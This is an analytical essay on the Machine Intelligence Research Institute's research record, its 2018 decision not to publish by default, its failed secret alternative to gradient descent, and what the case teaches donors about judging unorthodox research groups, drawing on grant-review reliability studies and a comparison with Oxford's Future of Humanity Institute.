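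The advisers' 2016 forecast has held up so far. Deep learning became the main route to powerful AI, and MIRI's theorems have had no visible part in making the resulting systems safe. MIRI's leaders gave up on the work for much the same reason the advisers had doubted it. Karnofsky had predicted that the institute's theory would most likely be irrelevant. On the evidence up to late 2026, he was right about this, though wrong about the importance of the problem.

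Sabien disagrees. He called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and wrote that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. This is true of corrigibility, though far more people have used the corrigibility paper's name for the problem than its equations.

A stronger defence is that the theory may have been early. The advisers' 20 years run until 2036, and AI could now speed up the work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for AI companies, and a contest in February that gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level problems. Demski said in 2024 that he was interested in using modern AI to speed up safety research. If a machine can now produce in a few days a proof that once took a team several years, much of the work could be done in the ten years left.

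Faster proofs would help most with precisely stated problems, and functional decision theory was never stated that precisely. Researchers would also have to show that a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a trained network whose goals nobody wrote down. An AI might eventually help with all of this, but until it does, the possibility is a reason to keep a few people working on the theory, but not yet to reverse the verdict.

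## Feedback loops and the 2018 decision not to publish by default

MIRI kept its agent-foundations team until 2024, eight years after Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the work would help. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 that the institute had no reliable way to tell whether its work was succeeding. He thought a lack of feedback loops was one of the main reasons charities achieve little. Unlike a company, which soon runs out of customers if it makes something useless, a charity can carry on for as long as donors like its aims.

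Karnofsky considered outside tests especially important for a group with such ambitious goals and high opinion of its own rationality. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly reports that the institute had recently begun to publish, but he found the goals in them either very basic, like designing a new website, or very vague, like publishing more papers. He also had not seen the staff admit that they had fallen short and explain what they would change.

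He suggested, among other things, inventing something harmless that people would buy. Such a product would have shown little about anyone's grasp of Friendly AI, so the institute had some reason to ignore the suggestion. It had less excuse for lacking clear goals, since a group can write down what it hopes to prove by a certain date even if nobody would pay for the proof.

From 2013 to 2017, MIRI opened its research to more outside review by sending papers to conferences and journals and giving Open Philanthropy some of its best recent work to evaluate. In 2018, it deliberately gave up much of this review when it decided not to publish by default.

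### Work "that we can never tell you about"

The institute's staff had worried since at least 2011 that their inventions might help somebody build an unfriendly AI. In June 2012 Muehlhauser, explaining on Less Wrong why the institute should write papers, joked that "Eliezer did some work with Marcello that we can never tell you about" does not convince most people that a group can do research. (Marcello was Herreshoff, Yudkowsky's later co-author.)

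MIRI was also nervous about results it did publish. Anna Salamon, who was on its board by 2018, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the paper involved no practical engineering. She said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

In November 2018, Nate Soares and several colleagues announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI called this research "nondisclosed by default". To release a result, someone would usually have to name a specific way that doing so would make AI safer.

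Soares said MIRI would make these decisions case by case, and might share a finding with everyone or only with another safety group that also worked in private. He was more definite about the closed retreats and research rooms that MIRI had begun to set up. Ideas from these would get out, if at all, only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everybody's active support. MIRI (2019) later compared its handling of nondisclosure to its flat management, in which it trusted researchers to judge for themselves what the work required.

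The policy went further than some supporters had expected. In 2017, a writer called Larks, who reviewed AI safety charities every year on the Effective Altruism Forum, had thought MIRI would add some secret research to its public programmes, not make nearly all of its research secret.

Some work stayed public. *Risks from Learned Optimization* came out in 2019. In 2020 Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings, and Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised paper by Kosoy and Alex Appel on the same subject as the draft that had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers. But MIRI (2020) warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

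### Why MIRI wanted secrecy

MIRI described the aim of its research as "deconfusion", or making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. Soares's example was infinity. A child who hears that infinity plus 8 is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too, but later ones such as Georg Cantor worked out clearer concepts, which anyone can now learn.

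Soares thought ideas that had not yet reached such clarity were of little use to other people. He compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could convey it only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. Most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced this to a few equations. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining its ideas to strangers took time away from improving them. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the purpose of the research, so he doubted readers were gaining much from them.

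Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. Several researchers, including him, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not checked, because they might have to share those ideas. In private, they could have an idea first and consider its consequences later, and they reported that their discussions ranged more widely.

His remaining reason was that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He explained the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, so that you know how large the rounding error can be. It makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so its inventors could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.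 MIRI should spread its theory as widely as possible if it resembled interval arithmetic, but publication might do harm if it was more like probability theory, and it could take five or ten years to find out which.

Soares conceded that this worry mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas could hardly speed up something deep learning was about to produce anyway. But MIRI's researchers disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. That precaution was sensible in 2018, but deep learning has since advanced very quickly without visible help from MIRI's mathematics, so the results MIRI withheld were probably less dangerous than it feared.

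### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares acknowledged several drawbacks to the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge how good they were. Other people working on the same problems would make slower progress without its ideas. MIRI would get fewer insights and less criticism from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also be a nuisance. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing progress elsewhere, but he expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

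MIRI therefore knowingly gave up outside feedback, which Karnofsky had said it lacked, in exchange for what Soares predicted would be "a significant net speed-up" in research. He said MIRI could adopt the policy because it needed donations less than before, and because other groups had taken over much of the outreach since the Puerto Rico conference.

Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, posted a link to the announcement on Less Wrong as *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), and readers discussed the decision in the comments. Ben Pace called secrecy a very bad strategy for building a field, but thought it made sense for a group concerned only with research. David Manheim said that people in biosecurity face a similar problem, and that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real burden. A reader planning a dissertation on corrigibility and related subjects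 feared spending it rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Donald Hobson pointed out that the people who would make the important discoveries might still be students, who learn a field by reading its existing work. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe.

### The programme nobody could read

MIRI said publicly that its main secret programme sought an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. In gradient descent, a computer measures how wrong the network's answers are, changes each of the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Fallenstein had started an early version of the programme in about 2015, and MIRI expanded it in 2017 with further ideas from Yudkowsky and Soares.

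The alternative was meant to be as widely applicable as gradient descent but understandable from the start, though it could be slower and less efficient. MIRI's programmers wrote much of the software in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that sorts the objects a program handles into kinds. They were also trying to build parts of a thinking system whose workings would be easy to see, and to run experiments on some of the harder alignment problems.

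In a comment on Bensinger's post, Charlie Steiner doubted that a new foundation would help much. He argued that any program that can recognise a cat will be complicated, whatever kind of model it uses. He thought the designers might still make it easier to understand by building it from small reusable pieces, each simple enough for a person to grasp. MIRI may have had a good answer, but it had said it would not share technical details any time soon.

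Soares guessed that most outsiders would think the work was only of academic interest. He said the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with weak support from practical demonstrations. Even people inside MIRI therefore had to judge progress largely by whether they felt less confused.

He did mention one definite result. While working on the new programme, he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is about machines that must trust their successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI (2018) told donors that it was forthcoming. The paper is not among the main publications MIRI listed for 2019 or the highlights it chose for 2020.

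### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019 Soares told donors that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, but expected exciting results on the central problems "reasonably soon". MIRI had added eight researchers in two years, with a ninth on the way, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

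A year later he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He had lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left before AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others turned to new experiments.

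The table shows these reports alongside MIRI's finances. The phrase for 2018 comes from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), and the fundraising totals come from its *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020). The 2017 spending figure comes from MIRI's tax filing on ProPublica, and the 2018 figure comes from Larks.

| Year | Spending | Year-end fundraiser | New general grant from Open Philanthropy | MIRI on the programme's progress |
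|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.12 million | $2.5 million | $3.75 million over three years | Programme announced |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $947,000 | None | "Steady and significant", but slower than it would like |
| 2019 | About $6 million | $601,120 | $2.65 million over two years | "Steady progress", but slower than expected |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | None held | $7.7 million | "Largely failed" |

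The totals cover all of MIRI's spending, including on its public mathematics and, in 2020, on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The failed programme therefore cost less, though MIRI described it as its largest focus of the period.

### How donors judged work they could not see

Larks compared each charity's published research with its budget. MIRI had produced almost nothing in 2018 by that measure. Larks found this awkward, because some research may be too dangerous to publish, and donors who refuse to fund secret research encourage researchers to reveal it. But donors who accept "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" invite charlatans. MIRI might be silent because it had important secrets, or because it had found nothing worth publishing but liked to believe otherwise.

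Larks considered a solution in which large donors would read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement. In the 2019 review, Larks was no more confident, and gave little weight to Soares's report of slow progress because what charities say about themselves mostly reflects how eager they are to promote themselves.

One reader commented on that review that outsiders had never checked MIRI's work much. The reader added that the few who tried, such as Christiano, mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed, and were unlikely to prove that it would fail. Another reader recalled that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI a substantial grant because of the logical induction paper, which anyone could read. The first reader agreed that MIRI should write up a few clear results, and feared learning after five years that its staff had long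 since realised the research was doomed.

Some donors stopped giving or held back. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 of its $1 million target. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or could no longer compare MIRI with other charities. Secrecy probably cost MIRI some money, but MIRI also listed seven other possible causes of the shortfall, including a fall in the value of cryptocurrency since 2017, changes in American tax law and the absence of any gift above $100,000, and it did not know how much each had contributed.

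Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI, although in 2017 it had acknowledged difficulty in judging the quality of even MIRI's published research. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) adds only that it saw the basic arguments for and against much as it had in earlier years, and it gave the same explanation for the far larger 2020 grant. Neither explanation shows whether any committee member had seen the secret research.

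By December 2020, MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. More than two thirds of this income came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 had wanted MIRI to raise half of its budget from other sources. Small donors could take Open Philanthropy's support as a recommendation, but its published reasons contained no new information for them.

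### From secret research to a public campaign

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It gave some support to its older research, helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, and published very pessimistic essays and discussions. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI said its leaders had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and that the public had reacted to warnings about extinction better than they expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

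Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was still best at research and should hire more people to do experiments and help governments set safety standards. MIRI kept a small amount of technical research but put most of its effort into asking governments for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Outreach was now its main activity, five years after Soares had insisted in 2018 that MIRI's work had nothing to do with it.

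A public campaign gets quicker feedback than a secret research programme, because MIRI can count readers and ask politicians what they thought. But nobody can yet measure whether the campaign has made a halt more likely. MIRI thought it was too early to judge what its book had achieved, and planned to hire somebody in 2026 to measure which arguments worked. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, nearly as much as in 2020.

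### Whether secrecy was to blame

Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who defended the agent-foundations team in the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, also defended a failed "research push of 2020/2021", probably meaning the programme begun in 2017. He said it had produced "(essentially) nothing", but he still thought it had been absolutely the right bet, an ambitious attempt at an idea that might have been amazing.

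There is a good case for his view. Most attempts to replace the foundations of a field fail, and MIRI had told donors in advance that this was speculative research. It gave up on the work after about three years, while it still had plenty of money. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute never admitted falling short or explained what it would change. In December 2020 MIRI plainly admitted the failure, although it did not yet know what to do next.

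Keeping the programme secret is harder to defend. Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed up the research, but MIRI found progress too slow in both 2019 and 2020. Publishing might have slowed the work further, and outsiders might not have persuaded MIRI, which had discounted the lukewarm reviews of 2016 before they were written. But experienced programmers or mathematicians who could read the work might at least have helped Soares decide which of his three explanations for the failure was right. If the theory was wrong, other researchers needed to know so that they didn't spend three years on it themselves.

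In the 2025 discussion, a critic asked for a list of MIRI's recent projects, with their costs and results. Sabien replied that MIRI published no full list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it wanted secrecy. He accepted that donors who wanted a definite result for their money should give MIRI less. The critic then asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, and pointed out that other charities with changing programmes had to answer such questions. Sabien named the agent-foundations work and the book as successes. He also said that people at MIRI seemed to be "pretty calibrated" about their projects, meaning that the projects worked about as often as they predicted.

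An outsider can't check that, because MIRI's staff made these estimates among themselves. In 2018 MIRI could have announced how likely it thought the programme was to succeed and what it expected to have by 2020 without revealing any technical details or dangerous ideas. It set public targets for hiring and fundraising, and reported when it missed them, but it set none for the research.

Karnofsky's complaint about feedback loops was therefore right in 2012, less so while MIRI was publishing, and right again from 2018, when MIRI chose to stop publishing by default. The programme's failure doesn't prove that feedback would have saved it, and by 2016, as he wrote for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky had changed his mind about how much weight feedback loops deserve in general. But he had also warned that without clear goals nobody could tell how the institute was doing, and from 2018 to 2020 its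 donors had to rely on Soares's word.

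## What the case teaches about judging unorthodox research groups

A donor in 2012 could judge the institute by its papers, its staff's credentials, its endorsements, the ways it tested itself and the clarity of its arguments. People tend to combine such signs into one opinion of a group. Any single opinion of the institute, good or bad, would have been wrong in at least one respect, because the institute had found a problem that researchers now take seriously, has so far failed to solve it with mathematics, and has influenced a great many people.

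### Five signs and three questions

The table rates how well each sign would have guided a donor on each question.

| Sign in 2012 | Was the problem real? | Would the theory help? | Would the group influence others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few papers | No guide | Weak guide | Misleading |
| Missing credentials | Misleading | Weak guide | Misleading |
| Missing endorsements | Misleading | Fair guide | Misleading |
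| No feedback loops | No guide | Good guide | No guide |
| Clarity of argument | Good guide | Good guide | Fair guide |

A neglected problem will have few papers about it whether or not it is real. The shortage of papers correctly suggested that little research was going on. But MIRI published far more technical work from 2013 on, and AI companies still found no use for the theory. MIRI's influence came mostly through blog posts, conversation and Bostrom's book, which a count of its papers leaves out.

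The researchers' lack of credentials was a misleading sign of how well they understood AI safety, because no university taught the subject. It gave some reason to doubt their mathematics, but the institute, renamed MIRI, later hired people with doctorates and the results were much the same.

Karnofsky wrongly doubted the problem because the Singularity Institute lacked endorsements, though experts have remained unenthusiastic about its theory. Tallinn, one enthusiastic donor with money and energy, turned out to matter more to the institute's influence than the lack of support from professors.

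The lack of feedback loops was a good reason to doubt that MIRI's theory would succeed, since the institute had no outside test that could have shown it needed to change course. That lack isn't evidence about whether the danger is real, because nobody gets feedback on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. MIRI did best at outreach, where it did get regular feedback. It could see how many people read the essays, came to the Summit and sent money.

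The clarity of the institute's arguments varied with the subject. In 2007, Karnofsky could follow the basic case for worrying about AI, and it has held up. But the institute never made clear why its mathematics would reduce the danger, and Dewey couldn't reconstruct that argument to his own satisfaction after more than 100 hours. Clarity also affected influence, since Bostrom's more careful version persuaded people whom the institute had not. Still, a clear argument can be wrong, and these judgments are much easier to make now than they would have been in 2012.

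### Karnofsky's second thoughts about feedback loops

When Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell in 2007, he thought one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable. As he recalled for Open Philanthropy, he believed people mostly arrive at good ideas by trying something, adjusting it based on the results and repeating this many times. Society does something similar when many people try different things and others copy whatever works. The institute seemed to rely on reasoning alone, so he expected little of it.

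Reading history changed his mind. Many of the 100 claimed philanthropic successes that GiveWell scanned involved less feedback than he expected and turned out fairly close to the original plan. Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA, the American defence research agency, seemed to have produced great value with very little competition or accountability. He was also struck by Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Bentham used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, and he argued for abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and ending laws against homosexual acts.

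Karnofsky still thought feedback loops were very powerful, and that even the people who most impressed him in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, gave them too little weight. But he no longer thought feedback loops were necessary. He became more interested in simple arguments that have surprising conclusions and no clear flaws and tend to make people uncomfortable, though he wanted to investigate them thoroughly before acting on them.

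Karnofsky's historical examples are weaker evidence than they look. We remember Bentham partly because later generations came to agree with him, and hardly anyone reads the philosophers who reasoned just as simply and were wrong. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by checking whether famous scientists had been badly wrong outside their own subjects. He found fewer cases than he expected, but famous scientists are also a selected group. Bell Labs engineers could also build a device and see whether it worked, and MIRI lacked that kind of feedback.

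MIRI's record supports his new view about finding problems and his old view about solving them. The staff identified the danger largely by argument, more than a decade before most AI researchers discussed it. They then worked for years on theory and software without a good outside test, and most of that work produced nothing useful. Perhaps this is because one good argument can be enough to notice a problem, while a solution takes many steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin it.

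### Betting on rare successes

Karnofsky had already applied some of this thinking to grants. In April 2016 he described a policy of "hits-based giving", under which Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90 per cent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough. He compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths with another of the same size that had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise do nothing. On average they do equal good, so he saw no reason to prefer the safe one. His examples of hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

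This reasoning can excuse any group, because even the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can claim to offer a small chance of an enormous benefit. A funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail and good ideas to be unpopular can explain away any failure or criticism.

Karnofsky saw the danger and tried to distinguish bold giving from arrogance. He said bold funders should admit their uncertainty, work hard to learn the case against their ideas, and follow ordinary ethics. These are good rules, but a group can be modest, honest and well-read and still pursue a fruitless theory.

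A better answer would be to count how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the winners, though he thought McCormick and the others came from short lists of prominent donors. That December, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to do the count in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to get it done.

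*Hits-Based Giving*, the current policy statement of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), requires more of applicants than the 2016 essay did. It says the funder tries to support only groups with clear goals and outputs that others can understand: "If we aren't sure what 'success' would look like, we don't fund the project." Staff also forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. The statement names some disappointments, such as malaria research that has not yet saved lives, but gives no overall success rate. MIRI's secret programme, which had no public research targets, would have struggled to meet the funder's standard unless MIRI had shared its goals privately.

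The choice in Karnofsky's example also depends heavily on the funder's judgement. If the risky grant has a 1 per cent chance of success instead of 10, it prevents 50 deaths on average, and the safe grant is ten times better. A hits-based funder must therefore be able to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance.

### How well reviewers agree

Research on grant review suggests that this kind of judgment is very hard. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from who reviewed them. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

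Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application by this formula. They used 3 to 5 on average. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers wouldn't help much, because lasting differences between reviewers explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

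Discussion can produce agreement without making the result more dependable. A study presented to NIH (2017), the main American funder of medical research, re-created review panels and found that members of the same panel agreed much more after talking. Their agreement was then 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement between different panels was −0.05, so an applicant's result depended heavily on which panel read the proposal.

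Conferences have a similar problem. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. If the organisers had run the process again, it would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. That is still better than choosing one paper in four at random, where a second draw would reject three quarters of the papers chosen in the first.

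Reviewers don't always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research fellowships and training grants, found high agreement among experts even before they met to discuss a proposal. Reviewers seem better at recognising weak work than at picking the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 per cent on the top-scoring ones.

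Agreement would matter less if high scores predicted good results. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants found that projects with worse scores later produced fewer citations and patents. But a reanalysis found that the scores identified only the top 2 per cent. Among the rest of the top 20 per cent, where funders usually have to draw the line, the scores were barely better than chance. Even the success of the top 2 per cent might partly reflect the advantages that famous scientists already have.

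Open Philanthropy's 2016 review gave each MIRI paper one or two outside readers. If one reading has a reliability of 0.25, two together have 0.40, so a donor should not have relied much on the verdict about any one paper. Reviews of finished papers may be somewhat more consistent than reviews of proposals. The lukewarm response of about a dozen people across several papers was better evidence.

### Novel papers and late recognition

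People who defend an unpopular group often say that original work takes time to win recognition. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, tested this by following citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 for 14 years. It counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant subjects. Only 11 per cent of papers made any new combination. Papers in the top 1 per cent of their field by this measure were classed as highly novel.

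The three wrote for VoxEU that highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of ranking in the most-cited 1 per cent of their field and year. But they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first three years, and they appeared in less prominent journals. The extra recognition came from other fields. Grant reviewers don't seem to seek out novelty either. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and its success at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder.

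So a donor shouldn't dismiss a new theory because nobody cites it for three years, or because specialists in the nearest field dislike it. But most novel papers still have little influence. If an ordinary paper has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a big hit, 40 per cent higher odds raise that to about 1.4 per cent. The study also used unusual combinations of references as a rough measure of originality, and citations don't show that an idea is correct. MIRI's best-known theorems are now ten years old or more, so late recognition is becoming a weaker excuse for them.

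### The same problem at Oxford

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the natural comparison because it worked on the same danger but had the academic standing the Singularity Institute lacked. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, funded it at Oxford in 2005 for an initial three years. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 with only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. The Singularity Institute had no journal papers in its first eleven years.

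But most of FHI's early output had little to do with AI. One major subject was the ethics of improving human abilities, which it had European Union money to study. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, admits that the staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and satisfy the university. AI became a main research topic only around 2011. The 40 papers were good evidence that FHI's staff could do academic work, but not that they had made progress on AI.

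FHI had more influence in universities and government than MIRI did, and probably more on the building of AI systems. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on threats to human survival. FHI's AI governance team became a separate organisation in 2021. Ough adds in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Jan Leike, after a period at FHI, helped create the method of training AI on people's ratings that companies now use for all the major language models. Leike did this work elsewhere, as MIRI's former colleagues did theirs.

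Oxford's name probably helped too. *Publishing Without Journals* describes a 2017 experiment in which reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous people and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't. Credentials can therefore predict an idea's influence even when they are weak evidence of its quality.

Despite all this, FHI closed on 16 April 2024. At its peak it had about 40 staff, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. But the faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, so much of the grant went unspent. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. FHI was also careless about university rules, and Sandberg concedes that it put too little effort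 into university politics. A senior researcher who resigned in 2021 criticised Bostrom's management. MIRI, which did not answer to a faculty, survived, although it ended its own agent-foundations team less than three months after FHI closed.

The cases of FHI and MIRI can't show that academic posts bring influence but reduce independence. The two weren't separate cases, since FHI started the blog from which Less Wrong developed, its researcher Stuart Armstrong co-wrote the corrigibility paper, and both groups depended on Open Philanthropy's money. They also differed in many ways besides credentials, including their leaders, subjects and country. People still discuss them because they became well known, so a fair test would start with a list of all the groups that looked equally odd in 2005, most of which have probably been forgotten.

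### What experts' silence is worth

An example with invented numbers makes Karnofsky's mistake about endorsements easier to see. Suppose 1,000 fringe groups each warn of some neglected danger, and 200 of the dangers are real. A donor who knows nothing else about a group should think its danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real. The donor then learns that no leading expert has endorsed the group.

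If few experts have looked at these warnings, nearly every group will lack an endorsement, whether or not it is right. For example, 90 per cent of the groups warning of real dangers might lack one, along with 98 per cent of the others. If many experts have looked, they will have endorsed most of the warnings about real dangers and a few of the false ones. Perhaps 10 per cent of the groups warning of real dangers would then still lack an endorsement, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

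| | Few experts have looked | Many experts have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger, no endorsement | 180 groups | 20 groups |
| No real danger, no endorsement | 784 groups | 640 groups |
| Chance that an unendorsed group is right | 180 ÷ 964 = 19% | 20 ÷ 660 = 3% |

The same silence hardly changes the donor's opinion if few experts have looked, but nearly settles the matter if many have. In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that many had looked, when in fact few had. A donor who thinks the two situations equally likely should put the chance at about 12 per cent, and can easily improve on that estimate by asking a few experts whether they have looked and what they concluded.

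The example leaves out that experts choose what to read, and they may skip an idea because it looks bad at a glance. If so, the fact that they haven't studied it is some evidence against it, though much weaker than if they had studied it and rejected it.

The same calculation counts against MIRI's theory. Open Philanthropy's advisers had examined the theory before they doubted it, so their doubts deserved more weight than the silence of 2012.

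### Practical tests and their costs

The simplest improvement is to judge a group's problem and its method separately. In 2012 a donor might have decided that the danger deserved serious work but that nothing yet showed this institute's mathematics would help. This takes two investigations, because someone who can check a theorem may know little about where AI is heading. It can also leave donors with a cause they believe in and no group they want to fund. Karnofsky's answer was to set money aside for a better group, but that money funds no research in the meantime.

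Donors can also match reviewers to the question, for instance by asking people who build AI systems, as well as logicians, whether a theorem would be useful. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* reports that reviewers spent a median of five hours on a British grant application. At that rate, the 8 to 14 reviewers that the Norwegian funders would need would spend a total of 40 to 70 hours on each proposal. There may not have been that many qualified people willing to review some of MIRI's papers. Donors can't count on experts to agree, either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more than ordinary panel members, contrary to their prediction, perhaps because the specialists noticed more to argue about.

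Forecasts are useful when a group writes them down before the work begins, because donors can then compare them with the results. MIRI could have done this even for its secret programme. But researchers who know that donors will score them may choose easy targets, or stick to an old plan after they have found a better one. Donors can learn very little about anybody's judgement from one forecast, so they need a series, which can take many years when research is slow.

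When a group won't publish its work, a few outsiders can read it in private and tell donors whether it is any good. MIRI allowed something like this for logical induction, but one of the two readers was Christiano, its long-time collaborator. A secretive group will prefer reviewers it already trusts, who are often its friends. A stranger's opinion would be more useful to donors, but the group would have to trust someone it doesn't know with the secret, and other donors would still have to accept the verdict without seeing the reasons for it.
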